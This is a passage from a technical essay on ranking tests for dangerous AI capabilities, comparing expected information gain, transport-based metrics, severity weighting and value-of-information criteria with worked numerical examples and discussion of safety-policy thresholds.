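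An error about how the test behaves on a model with R can therefore change the score a lot. Suppose the evaluator believes that the test always detects R, but it really does so 60% of the time. The probabilities of a pass and a fail are each wrong by 0.4, for a total of 0.8. The average of the growth profile under the prior is 10, so the bound on the change in score is

$$0.01 \times (1{,}000 + 10) \times 0.8 = 8.1.$$

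The score actually falls from 19.8 to 11.9, a change of 7.9. The bound is nearly exact here, so the sensitivity is real.

But the same error lowers R's score by 40% under every IPM. Under MMD at width 10, the score falls from 0.028 to 0.017, which is a small absolute change because the score was already small. If the test for O had the same flaw, its score under the same metric would fall by 0.18.

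MMD at width 10 is insensitive to errors about R because it gives R almost no weight. Widening the kernel gives R more weight, but it also makes errors about R matter more relative to errors about O. In this choice, no metric can let R's severity affect the ranking without also making the ranking vulnerable to mistakes about R.

Under Wasserstein-1, a test for R with no false positives ranks above the test for O as long as it detects R more than about 25% of the time. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand attempts would detect R 63% of the time and score 12.5. A hundred attempts would detect it only 9.5% of the time and score 1.9, so the evaluator should run the test for O instead. An evaluator using this criterion should therefore spend some effort measuring how well the test elicits R, since overestimating this could lead them to spend the budget on a test that would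 probably miss it.

Severity can also be uncertain. If the evaluator puts no upper limit on the harm that R could do, expected harm may be infinite, and the Wasserstein-1 criterion then gives no usable score. MMD would still produce a number, but it would carry little information about the most extreme catastrophes.

### The critical-region experiment

Kerrigan and colleagues tested a weighted distance on a version of their source-location problem that resembles the search for a dangerous capability. The experimenter again has 25 sensor readings to locate two sources on a plane. The priority is to learn quickly whether either source lies in a critical region, a disc of radius 1.5 to one side of the centre.

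The ordinary transport cost is the squared distance between two source positions plus the squared distance between two measurements. Kerrigan and colleagues multiply this cost by a weight that has a baseline of 1 and rises by thousands when a source's true position is in or near the critical region. A sensor position that would reveal such a source therefore scores very highly.

They measured progress by how much probability the experimenter still assigned to the wrong answer about the region. The weighted criterion lowered this probability much faster than EIG or the unweighted transport criterion, although the other two eventually lowered it too. Despite its early focus on the region, the weighted criterion located the sources about as accurately as the unweighted version.

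The same kind of weight would rank R first in the two-test example. Suppose the weight on moving probability is the full severity when the capability is present and zero when it is absent. Only positive results then add to the score, so an evaluator who mainly wants to be warned of danger might prefer this version. The scores are 2.5 for O and 9.9 for R, half their Wasserstein-1 scores.

However, the experiment does not show that a transport metric was necessary. Kerrigan and colleagues scored the question of whether a source lay in the region, but the only EIG they used for comparison was about the sources' positions. They argue that one can't easily adapt mutual information to settle this question before exploring the rest of the plane. But an evaluator can choose a different target for EIG. *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* (Tarek, 2026) makes the general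 point that any measure of the change from prior to posterior can apply to a quantity derived from the unknowns.

The calculation isn't difficult when the likelihood has a formula, as it does here:

1. Draw many pairs of source positions from the current beliefs.
2. Label each pair according to whether either source lies in the region.
3. For a possible measurement, average the likelihood over the pairs in each group.
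4. Use the two averages to calculate EIG about the label, as for any yes-or-no question.

The experimenter could add a small multiple of the EIG about the exact positions to keep some interest in them. This rule might well have settled the question as quickly as the weighted transport cost. Transport would still have an advantage for simulators that produce results but have no formula for the probabilities of those results.

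The event in this experiment also wasn't rare. Under the prior, each source has about an 18% chance of lying in the region, so the chance that at least one does is about one in three. The experiment supports weighting what matters, but it provides little evidence about a capability with a prior probability of 1%.

### The lack of evidence from AI evaluations

No published study appears to have used an IPM to choose between tests for dangerous capabilities. The evidence for these criteria comes from problems such as locating sources, learning consumers' preferences and measuring heat. Wu and colleagues suggest applying them next to choosing training data and learning human preferences.

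One line of research on language models estimates how often a model does something rare and harmful. Angell and colleagues conclude that evaluations must account for rare harmful outputs as well as the inputs that provoke them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance that a prompt drawn from a reference distribution leads a model to use an extreme amount of resources. It covers ten open-weight and two frontier models, and the estimates differ a lot between models and between sets of prompts. In both studies, the researchers had already decided which danger to measure, whereas an evaluator choosing between O and R still has to make that decision.

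The other approach chooses test questions by the distances between them. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) selects a small set of prompts from more than 61,000 across 35 benchmarks. Its most successful method turns each prompt into a numerical summary of its meaning and looks for a subset in which every original prompt has a close match. On 18 frontier models, this subset reproduced the full scores better than those chosen by twelve other methods. However, the method measures distances between prompts rather than between an evaluator's beliefs before and after a test. A few unusual prompts about a dangerous skill add little to the total it maximises, however severe the danger.

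### Multiplying EIG by severity

An evaluator can also account for severity without an IPM by multiplying each test's EIG by the severity of the capability it tests. The test for O then scores 10 × 1 = 10, and the test for R scores 1,000 × 0.081 = 81. The test for R scores about 8 times as high, which is twice its lead under Wasserstein-1. If one test provides information about several capabilities, the evaluator can multiply the EIG about each capability by that capability's severity and add the results.

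This rule keeps the score proper, because the multiplier for R is 1,000 whether or not the model has R. Adding noise to a test also can't raise its severity-weighted EIG, because noise can't raise the EIG about any single capability.

Severity-weighted EIG still gives extra weight to rare capabilities because of its logarithm. If R's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and its severity rises from 1,000 to 100,000, expected harm stays the same, but R's score rises from 81 to 147. An evaluator who wants to rank tests by expected harm would consider this an overcorrection. The effect is modest over this range, but it most favors the capabilities whose probabilities are most speculative.

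The rules also differ when a test makes errors. The last column below uses the earlier realistic test for R, which detects R 60% of the time and gives a false positive 2% of the time.

| Criterion | Error-free test for O | Error-free test for R | Realistic test for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 with severity as distance | 5 | 19.8 | 11.5 |
| Squared energy distance with severity as distance | 5 | 19.8 | 2.6 |
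| Severity times EIG | 10 | 81 | 23 |

Criteria that rank perfect tests the same way can disagree when the tests make errors. The squared energy distance now ranks the test for O first. After a positive result on the realistic test, the probability of R is only 23%, because false positives outnumber true ones. Squaring greatly lowers this test's score, since it gives more weight to one large change in belief than to several smaller ones. But a rise from 1% to 23% in the probability of a catastrophic capability is alarming, and most evaluators would want to know about it.

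An older measure, weighted entropy, lets equally improbable events count differently. As *Weighted entropy* (2017) explains, it multiplies each term of the entropy formula by a weight w:

$$H_w = \sum_\theta w(\theta)\,p(\theta)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(\theta)}.$$

If the weight is the severity when a capability is present and zero when it is absent, an error-free test reduces weighted entropy by 5 for O and by 66 for R. The reduction depends on whether the capability is probably absent or probably present. Raising the prior for R from 0.01 to 0.99 would lower the reduction from 66 to 14 but leave the EIG and Wasserstein-1 scores unchanged.

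Designers of clinical trials already use such weights. *An information-theoretic approach for selecting arms in clinical trials* (2017) presents a method for choosing the next treatment by an information gain that gives more weight to outcomes near a clinical target, and *A response-adaptive multi-arm design for continuous endpoints* (2024) applies a similar idea to continuous measurements. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities would put the weight on harm instead. The drawback, described in *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (2018), is that weighted entropy no longer measures the expected amount of information in a sample. Multiplying ordinary EIG by severity is easier to interpret.

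The evaluator doesn't need an IPM to account for severity. The test for R ranks first because of the figure of 1,000, which someone has to estimate and defend whichever formula it goes into. IPMs are more useful when the unknown is a graded scale, because they can treat a small error in estimated harm as less serious than a large one, whereas severity-weighted EIG applies one multiplier to the whole capability.

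Both rules can still select a useless test. Suppose the evaluator already knows that a model has a third capability, and that its severity is either 1,000 or 3,000 with equal probability. A test that reveals the severity has an expected Wasserstein-1 distance of 1,000, about 50 times the score of the test for R. Its severity-weighted EIG is also at least 1,000. If mitigation costs 20 and removes the harm completely, the evaluator should mitigate regardless of the result, so the test would use up the budget without changing the decision.

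## Choosing tests by the decisions they could change

An evaluator who will mitigate regardless of a test's result has no reason to run the test. To rank tests this way, the evaluator has to list the available actions and specify the loss from each in each state of the world. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, treated the choice of whether to experiment as part of the decision. The value of a test is then the expected reduction in loss from choosing an action after seeing the result rather than before.

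### The value of the two tests

Let L(a, θ) be the loss from taking action a when the true state is θ. The value of information is

$$\mathrm{VOI} = \min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,\theta)] - \sum_y p(y)\,\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,\theta)\mid y].$$

The first term is the expected loss from the best action without the test. The second is the average expected loss when the evaluator picks the best action for each result. In the two-test example, the evaluator can either mitigate a capability, which incurs a fixed loss, or leave it alone and accept the harm if the model has it.

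| | Capability O | Capability R |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of mitigating | 6 | 20 |
| Expected loss from leaving it alone | 5 | 10 |
| Best action without a test | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |
| Expected loss with an error-free test | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 |
| Value of the test | 2 | 9.8 |

The test for R is worth almost five times as much as the test for O, although it has a twelfth of the expected information gain (EIG). Choosing by EIG can do much worse. *Search as Computation Allocation* constructs problems in which the most informative option has an arbitrarily small fraction of the best option's value.

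The value of information is measured in the same units as harm, so the evaluator can compare it with the cost of the test. If each test cost 3 units, the test for R would be worth running but the test for O would not. The value of information can't be negative, because the evaluator can ignore the result.

A test that makes errors can't be worth more than one that reveals the truth. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (2026) calls the value of the first the expected value of sample information and the value of the second the expected value of perfect information, which are the standard names. A perfect test for R is worth 9.8. The realistic test detects R 60% of the time when it is present and gives a false positive 2% of the time when it is absent. It saves 980 units with probability 0.006 and wastes 20 with probability 0.0198, so it is worth 5.5, which is still more than a perfect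 test for O.

### The cost of mitigation

If mitigating R caused a loss of only 0.5, the evaluator would do it without testing, because the expected harm from not mitigating is 10. A test could then only avoid the 0.5 loss in the 99% of cases where the model lacks R, so its value would be 0.495. The Wasserstein-1 score with severity as the distance would still be 19.8, since it depends only on severity and probability.

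| Cost of mitigating R | Best action without a test | Value of the test | Wasserstein-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Mitigate | 0.495 | 19.8 |
| 10 | Either | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| 20 | Leave it alone | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 500 | Leave it alone | 5 | 19.8 |
| 1,000 | Leave it alone | 0 | 19.8 |

The test is worth most when mitigation costs as much as the expected harm, because neither action then looks better before the test. Its value is then half the Wasserstein-1 score. Both results hold for any test of a single capability, with or without errors, if the only choice is whether to pay a fixed cost to remove the harm. An evaluator who knows the severity but not the cost of mitigation can therefore halve the Wasserstein score to find the most a test could be worth. If the cost is known, using it gives a better estimate of the test's value.

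### Weak tests that are worth running together

At a mitigation cost of 20, the evaluator should mitigate R only if its probability is above 2%, since 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. The prior is 1%, so a single test has value only if some result can raise the probability above 2%. Such a result must be at least 2.02 times as likely from a model with R as from one without it.

Suppose a weak test is positive for 60% of models with R and 40% of models without it. A positive result raises the probability of R to only 1.5%, so the evaluator wouldn't mitigate after either result, and the test has no value on its own. But two positive results from independent tests like this raise the probability to 2.2%, which is enough to justify mitigation.

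| Number of weak tests | Value together | Value per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.29 |

An evaluator who looked only one test ahead would never start testing. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) faced this problem in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, because a single measurement rarely gave a candidate enough support for a cautious decision maker. For each option, they calculated the average value per measurement over different numbers of further measurements and used the highest average as the option's score. They recalculated the scores after each result. Under that rule, an evaluator would score the weak test at 0.32 and plan to run it five times.

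These figures depend on the tests making independent errors. If one overlooked shortcut causes the false positives in all ten, the evaluator learns little more from ten than from one.

### Measuring uncertainty by what is at stake

DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, showed how EIG and the value of information are related. He gave each probability distribution a number for its uncertainty and defined the information in an experiment as the expected fall in that number. He left the choice of uncertainty function open, and suggested deriving it from the loss function when the experimenter has one. Different losses give the two tests different values:

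| Loss | Test for O | Test for R |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on a reported probability, in bits (EIG) | 1 | 0.081 |
| One point for guessing wrongly | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Squared error of a reported probability | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Harm and cost of mitigation | 2 | 9.8 |

For R, the uncertainty that matters to the evaluator is the loss they expect from not knowing the truth. If q is the current probability of R, this loss is the smaller of 980q and 20(1 − q). It is 9.8 at the prior of 1%, peaks at 19.6 when q is 2%, and falls to 10 when q is 50%. Entropy, by contrast, peaks at 50%, where the evaluator would already have decided to mitigate.

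An uncertainty function must not rise on average, whatever the experiment. DeGroot proved that, with finitely many states, a function meets this requirement exactly when it is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never goes above the graph. Bect and Zhu (2026) prove in *Uncertainty functionals revisited* that concavity is still necessary with infinitely many states but no longer sufficient.

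They also describe a family of functions that includes the average distance between two independent draws from a distribution. The expected fall in this average equals the expected squared energy distance between the prior and the posterior, so the squared energy distance is one of DeGroot's measures.

The expected Wasserstein-1 distance is not an expected fall in a fixed measure of uncertainty, because such falls have to add up over successive tests and expected Wasserstein distances don't. Ginebra shows that a measure of information can be valid without being an expected fall in uncertainty.

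### When the criteria must agree

One test is at least as good as another for every purpose if someone can reproduce the second test's results by adding noise to the first's. The statistician David Blackwell found this condition, and Ginebra later required every measure of information to respect it. Blackwell's theorem states that, with finitely many states, the condition holds exactly when the first test leads to an expected loss at least as low in every decision problem, whatever the prior. When it holds, EIG, the value of information and the expected Wasserstein distance can therefore never rank the second test strictly higher.

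With only two states, Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, shows that the comparison comes down to the rates of false positives and false negatives. Here are three possible tests for R:

| | Careful test | Sensitive test | Poor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects R | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| False positives | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| EIG (bits) | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Wasserstein-1 score | 11.5 | 13.9 | 8.9 |
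| Value if mitigation costs 20 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Value if mitigation costs 10 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 4.5 |

The careful test has fewer errors of both kinds than the poor test, so it ranks higher in every row. Blackwell's order does not rank the careful test against the sensitive one, and the criteria give different rankings. The evaluator should prefer the careful test if false alarms lead to expensive mitigation, and the sensitive test if mitigation is cheaper. Neither EIG nor the Wasserstein score takes the cost of mitigation into account.

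If one hacking test detects the capability more often and raises fewer false alarms than another at the same price, evaluators can drop the second without estimating any harms. This shortcut doesn't apply to the tests for O and R, because those tests concern different capabilities.

### Upper limits on a test's value

An integral probability metric (IPM) can also set a ceiling on the value of information, if its class of functions is large enough. The argument has four steps:

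1. Let a₀ be the best action before the test and a₁ the best action after a certain result. Let g(θ) be the loss that switching from a₀ to a₁ would save if the true state were θ.
2. After the result, the average of g is what the evaluator gains by switching. Before it, the average of g was zero or negative, because a₀ was the best action.
3. The gain is therefore at most the difference between these two averages. An IPM is the largest such difference for any function in its class, so if g is in the class, the gain can't exceed the IPM.
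4. Averaging over the possible results shows that the value of information can't exceed the expected IPM from prior to posterior.

For R, switching to mitigation reduces the loss by 980 if the model has R and increases it by 20 if it doesn't. The reduction therefore differs by 1,000 between the two states, so as a function of the state it belongs to the class for the Wasserstein-1 distance with severity as the ground distance. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) proves a closely related result, that a Wasserstein distance limits how much the lowest achievable expected loss can differ between two distributions.

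The function isn't in the class for maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a kernel of width 10. The MMD score of 0.028 for the test for R therefore doesn't bound the test's value unless the evaluator first multiplies the score by about 700.

EIG sets a looser limit. *Myopic Bayesian Design of Experiments via Posterior Sampling and Probabilistic Programming* (2018) gives a version of Pinsker's inequality, which says that if a function takes values between 0 and B, its averages under two distributions differ by at most B times the square root of half their KL divergence. *Search as Computation Allocation* has a matching bound on the value of a computation:

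$$\mathrm{VOI} \le L_{\max}\sqrt{\mathrm{EIG}/2}.$$

Here EIG is in nats and the loss lies between 0 and L_max.

| | Test for O | Test for R |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 2 | 9.8 |
| Limit from the Wasserstein-1 score | 5 | 19.8 |
| Limit from EIG | 5.9 | 167 |

A low EIG proves that a test isn't worth much only if it is very low compared with the stakes. The EIG of the test for R would have to be below 0.000008 nats to prove that the test was worth less than 2. The test's actual EIG is about 7,000 times larger, so the low EIG is no reason to skip the test.

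Such limits can be loose in practice. *Price Information Is Not Enough* (Le Roux-Tardif, 2026) derives a limit on how much a price forecast can add to the revenue of a battery that buys and sells electricity, using the same step as above from the Wasserstein distance to the square root of the information. On 939 days of French prices, with a moderately noisy forecast, the limit was at least 115 times what even perfect foresight would have added, so it could not distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

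### Designing the criterion around the loss

Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, apply DeGroot's approach to active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to label before training on them. They derive the rule for choosing examples from the loss that matters after training. Applying this rule normally requires finding the best action for every possible result, but they prove that a shortcut works for a broad class of losses, including log loss and squared error with extra weight on some outcomes.

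In one experiment, an algorithm learned a curve from 28 points, and errors mattered more where the curve was high. The table gives the average test loss.

| Rule for choosing points | Ordinary squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.92 | 343 |
| Matched to ordinary error | 0.34 | 107 |
| Matched to weighted error | 1.59 | 72 |

Each rule did best on the loss it was designed for. The rule matched to weighted error did worse than random choice on the ordinary loss, so using a criterion built around the wrong stakes can be worse than choosing at random. In three classification problems, where two classes counted 50 times as much as the others, the matched rule again helped reduce the weighted loss.

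Huang and colleagues also show that weighting the loss has the same effect as changing the prior. If log loss counts 100 times as much when R is present, the test for R gets the score it would have if R's prior were about 50%, multiplied by the average weight, 1.99. The result is 1.99 bits, compared with 1 bit for the test for O at an ordinary weight. This weighted log loss doesn't reward honest reports, but it is still a sound basis for choosing tests because the expected loss from the best available action is always concave.

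An evaluator who only has to decide whether to mitigate doesn't need the shortcut, because comparing two actions for each test result is easy. Huang and colleagues' method is more useful when the output is a forecast on a graded scale, such as the expected damage from a cyberattack, and errors matter more at the high end of that scale.

### When someone else acts on the result

These results all assume that whoever acts on the test chooses the best action given the evaluator's beliefs and aims. In practice, a company's board or a regulator may make the decision, or a written policy may already specify the response to each test result. Iqbal and Rainforth study experiments in which a rule the experimenter can't change determines the action taken on the results. They split the expected loss into the loss that would remain if the experimenter chose the action and the extra loss from following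 the rule instead.

They prove that more information can then increase the expected loss. With finitely many states and a rule that acts on the experimenter's probabilities, more information is guaranteed to be harmless only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of those probabilities. Suppose a policy requires mitigation only if the probability of R is above 10%. At 11%, the policy requires mitigation and the expected loss is 20. Suppose a further test would move the probability to 9% or 13% with equal chance. At 9%, the policy does not require mitigation and the expected loss is 90. At 13%, it does and the expected loss is still 20. The test therefore raises the expected loss from 20 to 55.

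No criterion based on reducing uncertainty, EIG included, can reproduce the correct ranking under such a rule. These criteria never penalise extra information.

Le Roux-Tardif found the same effect in the battery data. Traders who scheduled the battery as if a noisy forecast were the true price earned less than traders who ignored it. At one noise level, the shortfall was 121% of what perfect foresight would have added. A rule that discounted the forecast still fell short by 46%, but did better when the forecast was almost pure noise.

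The simulations by Iqbal and Rainforth show how much the decision rule can change the best design. In one, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods in 16 zones before a sceptical buyer decides whether to accept it. The buyer suspects four of the zones and accepts only if at least 80% sure that the batch is good. A policy trained on the buyer's rule made 96% of its first five inspections in those four zones. A second policy, trained to satisfy the manufacturer, made 15% there and usually stopped early, and the buyer accepted fewer than 1% of the batches. The second policy's average loss was 0.65, compared with 0.27 for the first and 0.52 for random inspection.

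An AI evaluator who reports to a sceptical board could make the same mistake by stopping the tests once they are convinced themselves. If the evaluator doesn't know who will act on the results, Iqbal and Rainforth suggest minimising either the average or the largest loss across the plausible decision rules. They warn that a design for one rule can perform poorly under another, and that minimising the largest loss protects only against the rules the evaluator has included.

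### Fixed capability thresholds

Many safety policies attach consequences to a test score, which makes them fixed rules of this kind. Suppose a policy requires mitigation of R whenever a test is positive, and the developer runs the weak test, which is positive for 60% of models with R and 40% of those without it. The policy then requires mitigation 40.2% of the time, with a loss of 20 each time, and the probability that the model has R but the test misses it is 0.004. The expected loss is 12.0, compared with 10 if nobody runs the test. An evaluator who was free to interpret the result would ignore it, and the expected loss would stay at 10.

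False reassurance can do more harm. Suppose that the probability of R is 5%, so the developer already mitigates, at a loss of 20, but its policy is to lift the mitigation if the model scores below the threshold. The test consists of 100 attempts, and a model with R succeeds in 0.1% of them. The model will almost certainly fail every attempt, which lowers the probability of R only to 4.5%. The developer lifts the mitigation anyway, and the expected loss rises from 20 to about 45. It would take about 950 failed attempts to bring the probability below 2%.

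Developers can still use thresholds, which are easier to audit than an evaluator's judgment and harder to bend under commercial pressure. But each threshold should come with a minimum detection rate for the test, so that developers can't remove a model's safeguards on the basis of a weak test. Developers can also treat an inconclusive result as a reason for caution, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Iqbal and Rainforth add a reason for developers to publish all their results. A regulator who understands the tests, sees all the results, updates correctly and then chooses the best action for its own aims can't expect to do worse with the data than without it, even if the developer chose the tests strategically. That guarantee fails if the developer withholds some results and the regulator treats the rest as if they were complete.

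### Severities and priors as guesses

The value of information is hard to use because it depends on numbers nobody knows. The severity of a new kind of catastrophe is a guess, and experts disagree about whether a model can cause it, so an evaluator can produce almost any ranking of tests by adjusting the severity and the probability. Using EIG instead doesn't solve this, because EIG also needs the prior and ignores severity altogether.

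A better response is to check how far each guess can move before the ranking changes:

| Assumption about R | Value in the example | Range in which R's test is worth more than O's |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1% | About 0.2% to 90% |
| Severity | 1,000 | Above about 220 |
| Cost of mitigation | 20 | About 2 to 800 |

People who disagree about whether the prior is 0.5% or 20% can still agree to run the test for R first. But each range holds the other assumptions fixed, and several could be wrong at once. If the prior and the severity are both three times too high, the test for R is worth only about 1, and the test for O should come first. Evaluators should vary the assumptions together as well as one at a time.

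If the unknown is the amount of harm, measured on a continuous scale, disagreement about the most extreme outcomes affects some criteria more than others. Wu and colleagues' guarantees against errors in the prior and in the likelihood rank the metrics in the same order, with Wasserstein-1 the most sensitive to the tails.

Another objection is that the value of information counts only the actions the evaluator has listed. A surprising result might suggest a safeguard that nobody had considered, and EIG partly accounts for that kind of learning. Lindley meant his measure for experiments of this sort. It makes sense to keep part of a research budget for such experiments, but a test that a developer must run before release is meant to inform a decision.

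### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Suppose someone describes a catastrophe with a severity of a billion and a probability of one in a million. Its expected harm is 1,000, 100 times that of R, so a test for it would have a Wasserstein-1 score about 100 times that of the test for R. Anyone could then remove every other test from the list by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

The value of information is less vulnerable to extreme severities. If mitigation costs 20, the evaluator would mitigate without testing, so an error-free test could save at most 20, even if the severity were raised to a trillion. But this only moves the problem from testing to mitigation, because the evaluator now has to pay 20 for every such story. The most a test could be worth is also much higher if the only effective mitigation is to abandon the model.

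One reply is to cap severity. With a cap of 10,000, the one-in-a-million catastrophe has an expected harm of 0.01, and R isn't affected. But a cap of 200 would put the test for O ahead of the test for R. A cap also makes everything above it count as equally bad, so the end of civilisation might count the same as a disaster that kills a small fraction of humanity. People who think extinction is uniquely bad will reject that, and they have a point. The evaluator should at least publish the cap so that others can see which threats it affects.

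Ignoring all probabilities below a cut-off is less satisfactory, because an evaluator could divide any threat into narrower scenarios until each fell below the cut-off, and then ignore the whole threat.

### Limiting regret and setting a minimum

When people can't agree on a prior, they can compare tests by their worst-case regret. The regret of a choice is how much less value it has than the best available test under a given set of assumptions. Suppose three experts put the probability of R at 0.1%, 1% and 5%:

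| Probability of R | Value of R's test | Regret from testing O | Regret from testing R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 17 | 0 |
| Worst case | | 17 | 1.02 |

Testing R has a much smaller worst-case regret. Even if another expert gave R no chance at all, the regret from testing it would be only 2, the value of the forgone test for O. Ranking tests by their lowest EIG over a set of priors had the opposite effect, because that rule doesn't count what the evaluator would miss by skipping a test.

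One expert with an extreme view can determine the worst case, so the evaluator still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Adding a third test can also change which of the first two has the lower worst-case regret.

A simpler safeguard is to guarantee some testing for every threat above a stated severity, then spend the rest of the budget on the tests with the highest value. The mix of tests that Bova and colleagues favour has a similar benefit, since it limits how long a model can be past a danger threshold before anyone notices. A guaranteed minimum also helps as models become more capable, because a test that finds nothing today may be needed for the next model.

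The minimum should be a detection rate, not a number of hours or attempts. If a model with R succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 100 attempts is worth only 0.9, less than half the value of the test for O, while a test of 1,000 attempts is worth 6.2. If evaluators lack the resources to test adequately for every severe threat, they could do so for some and record the others as untested, so that nobody mistakes a token test for evidence of safety.
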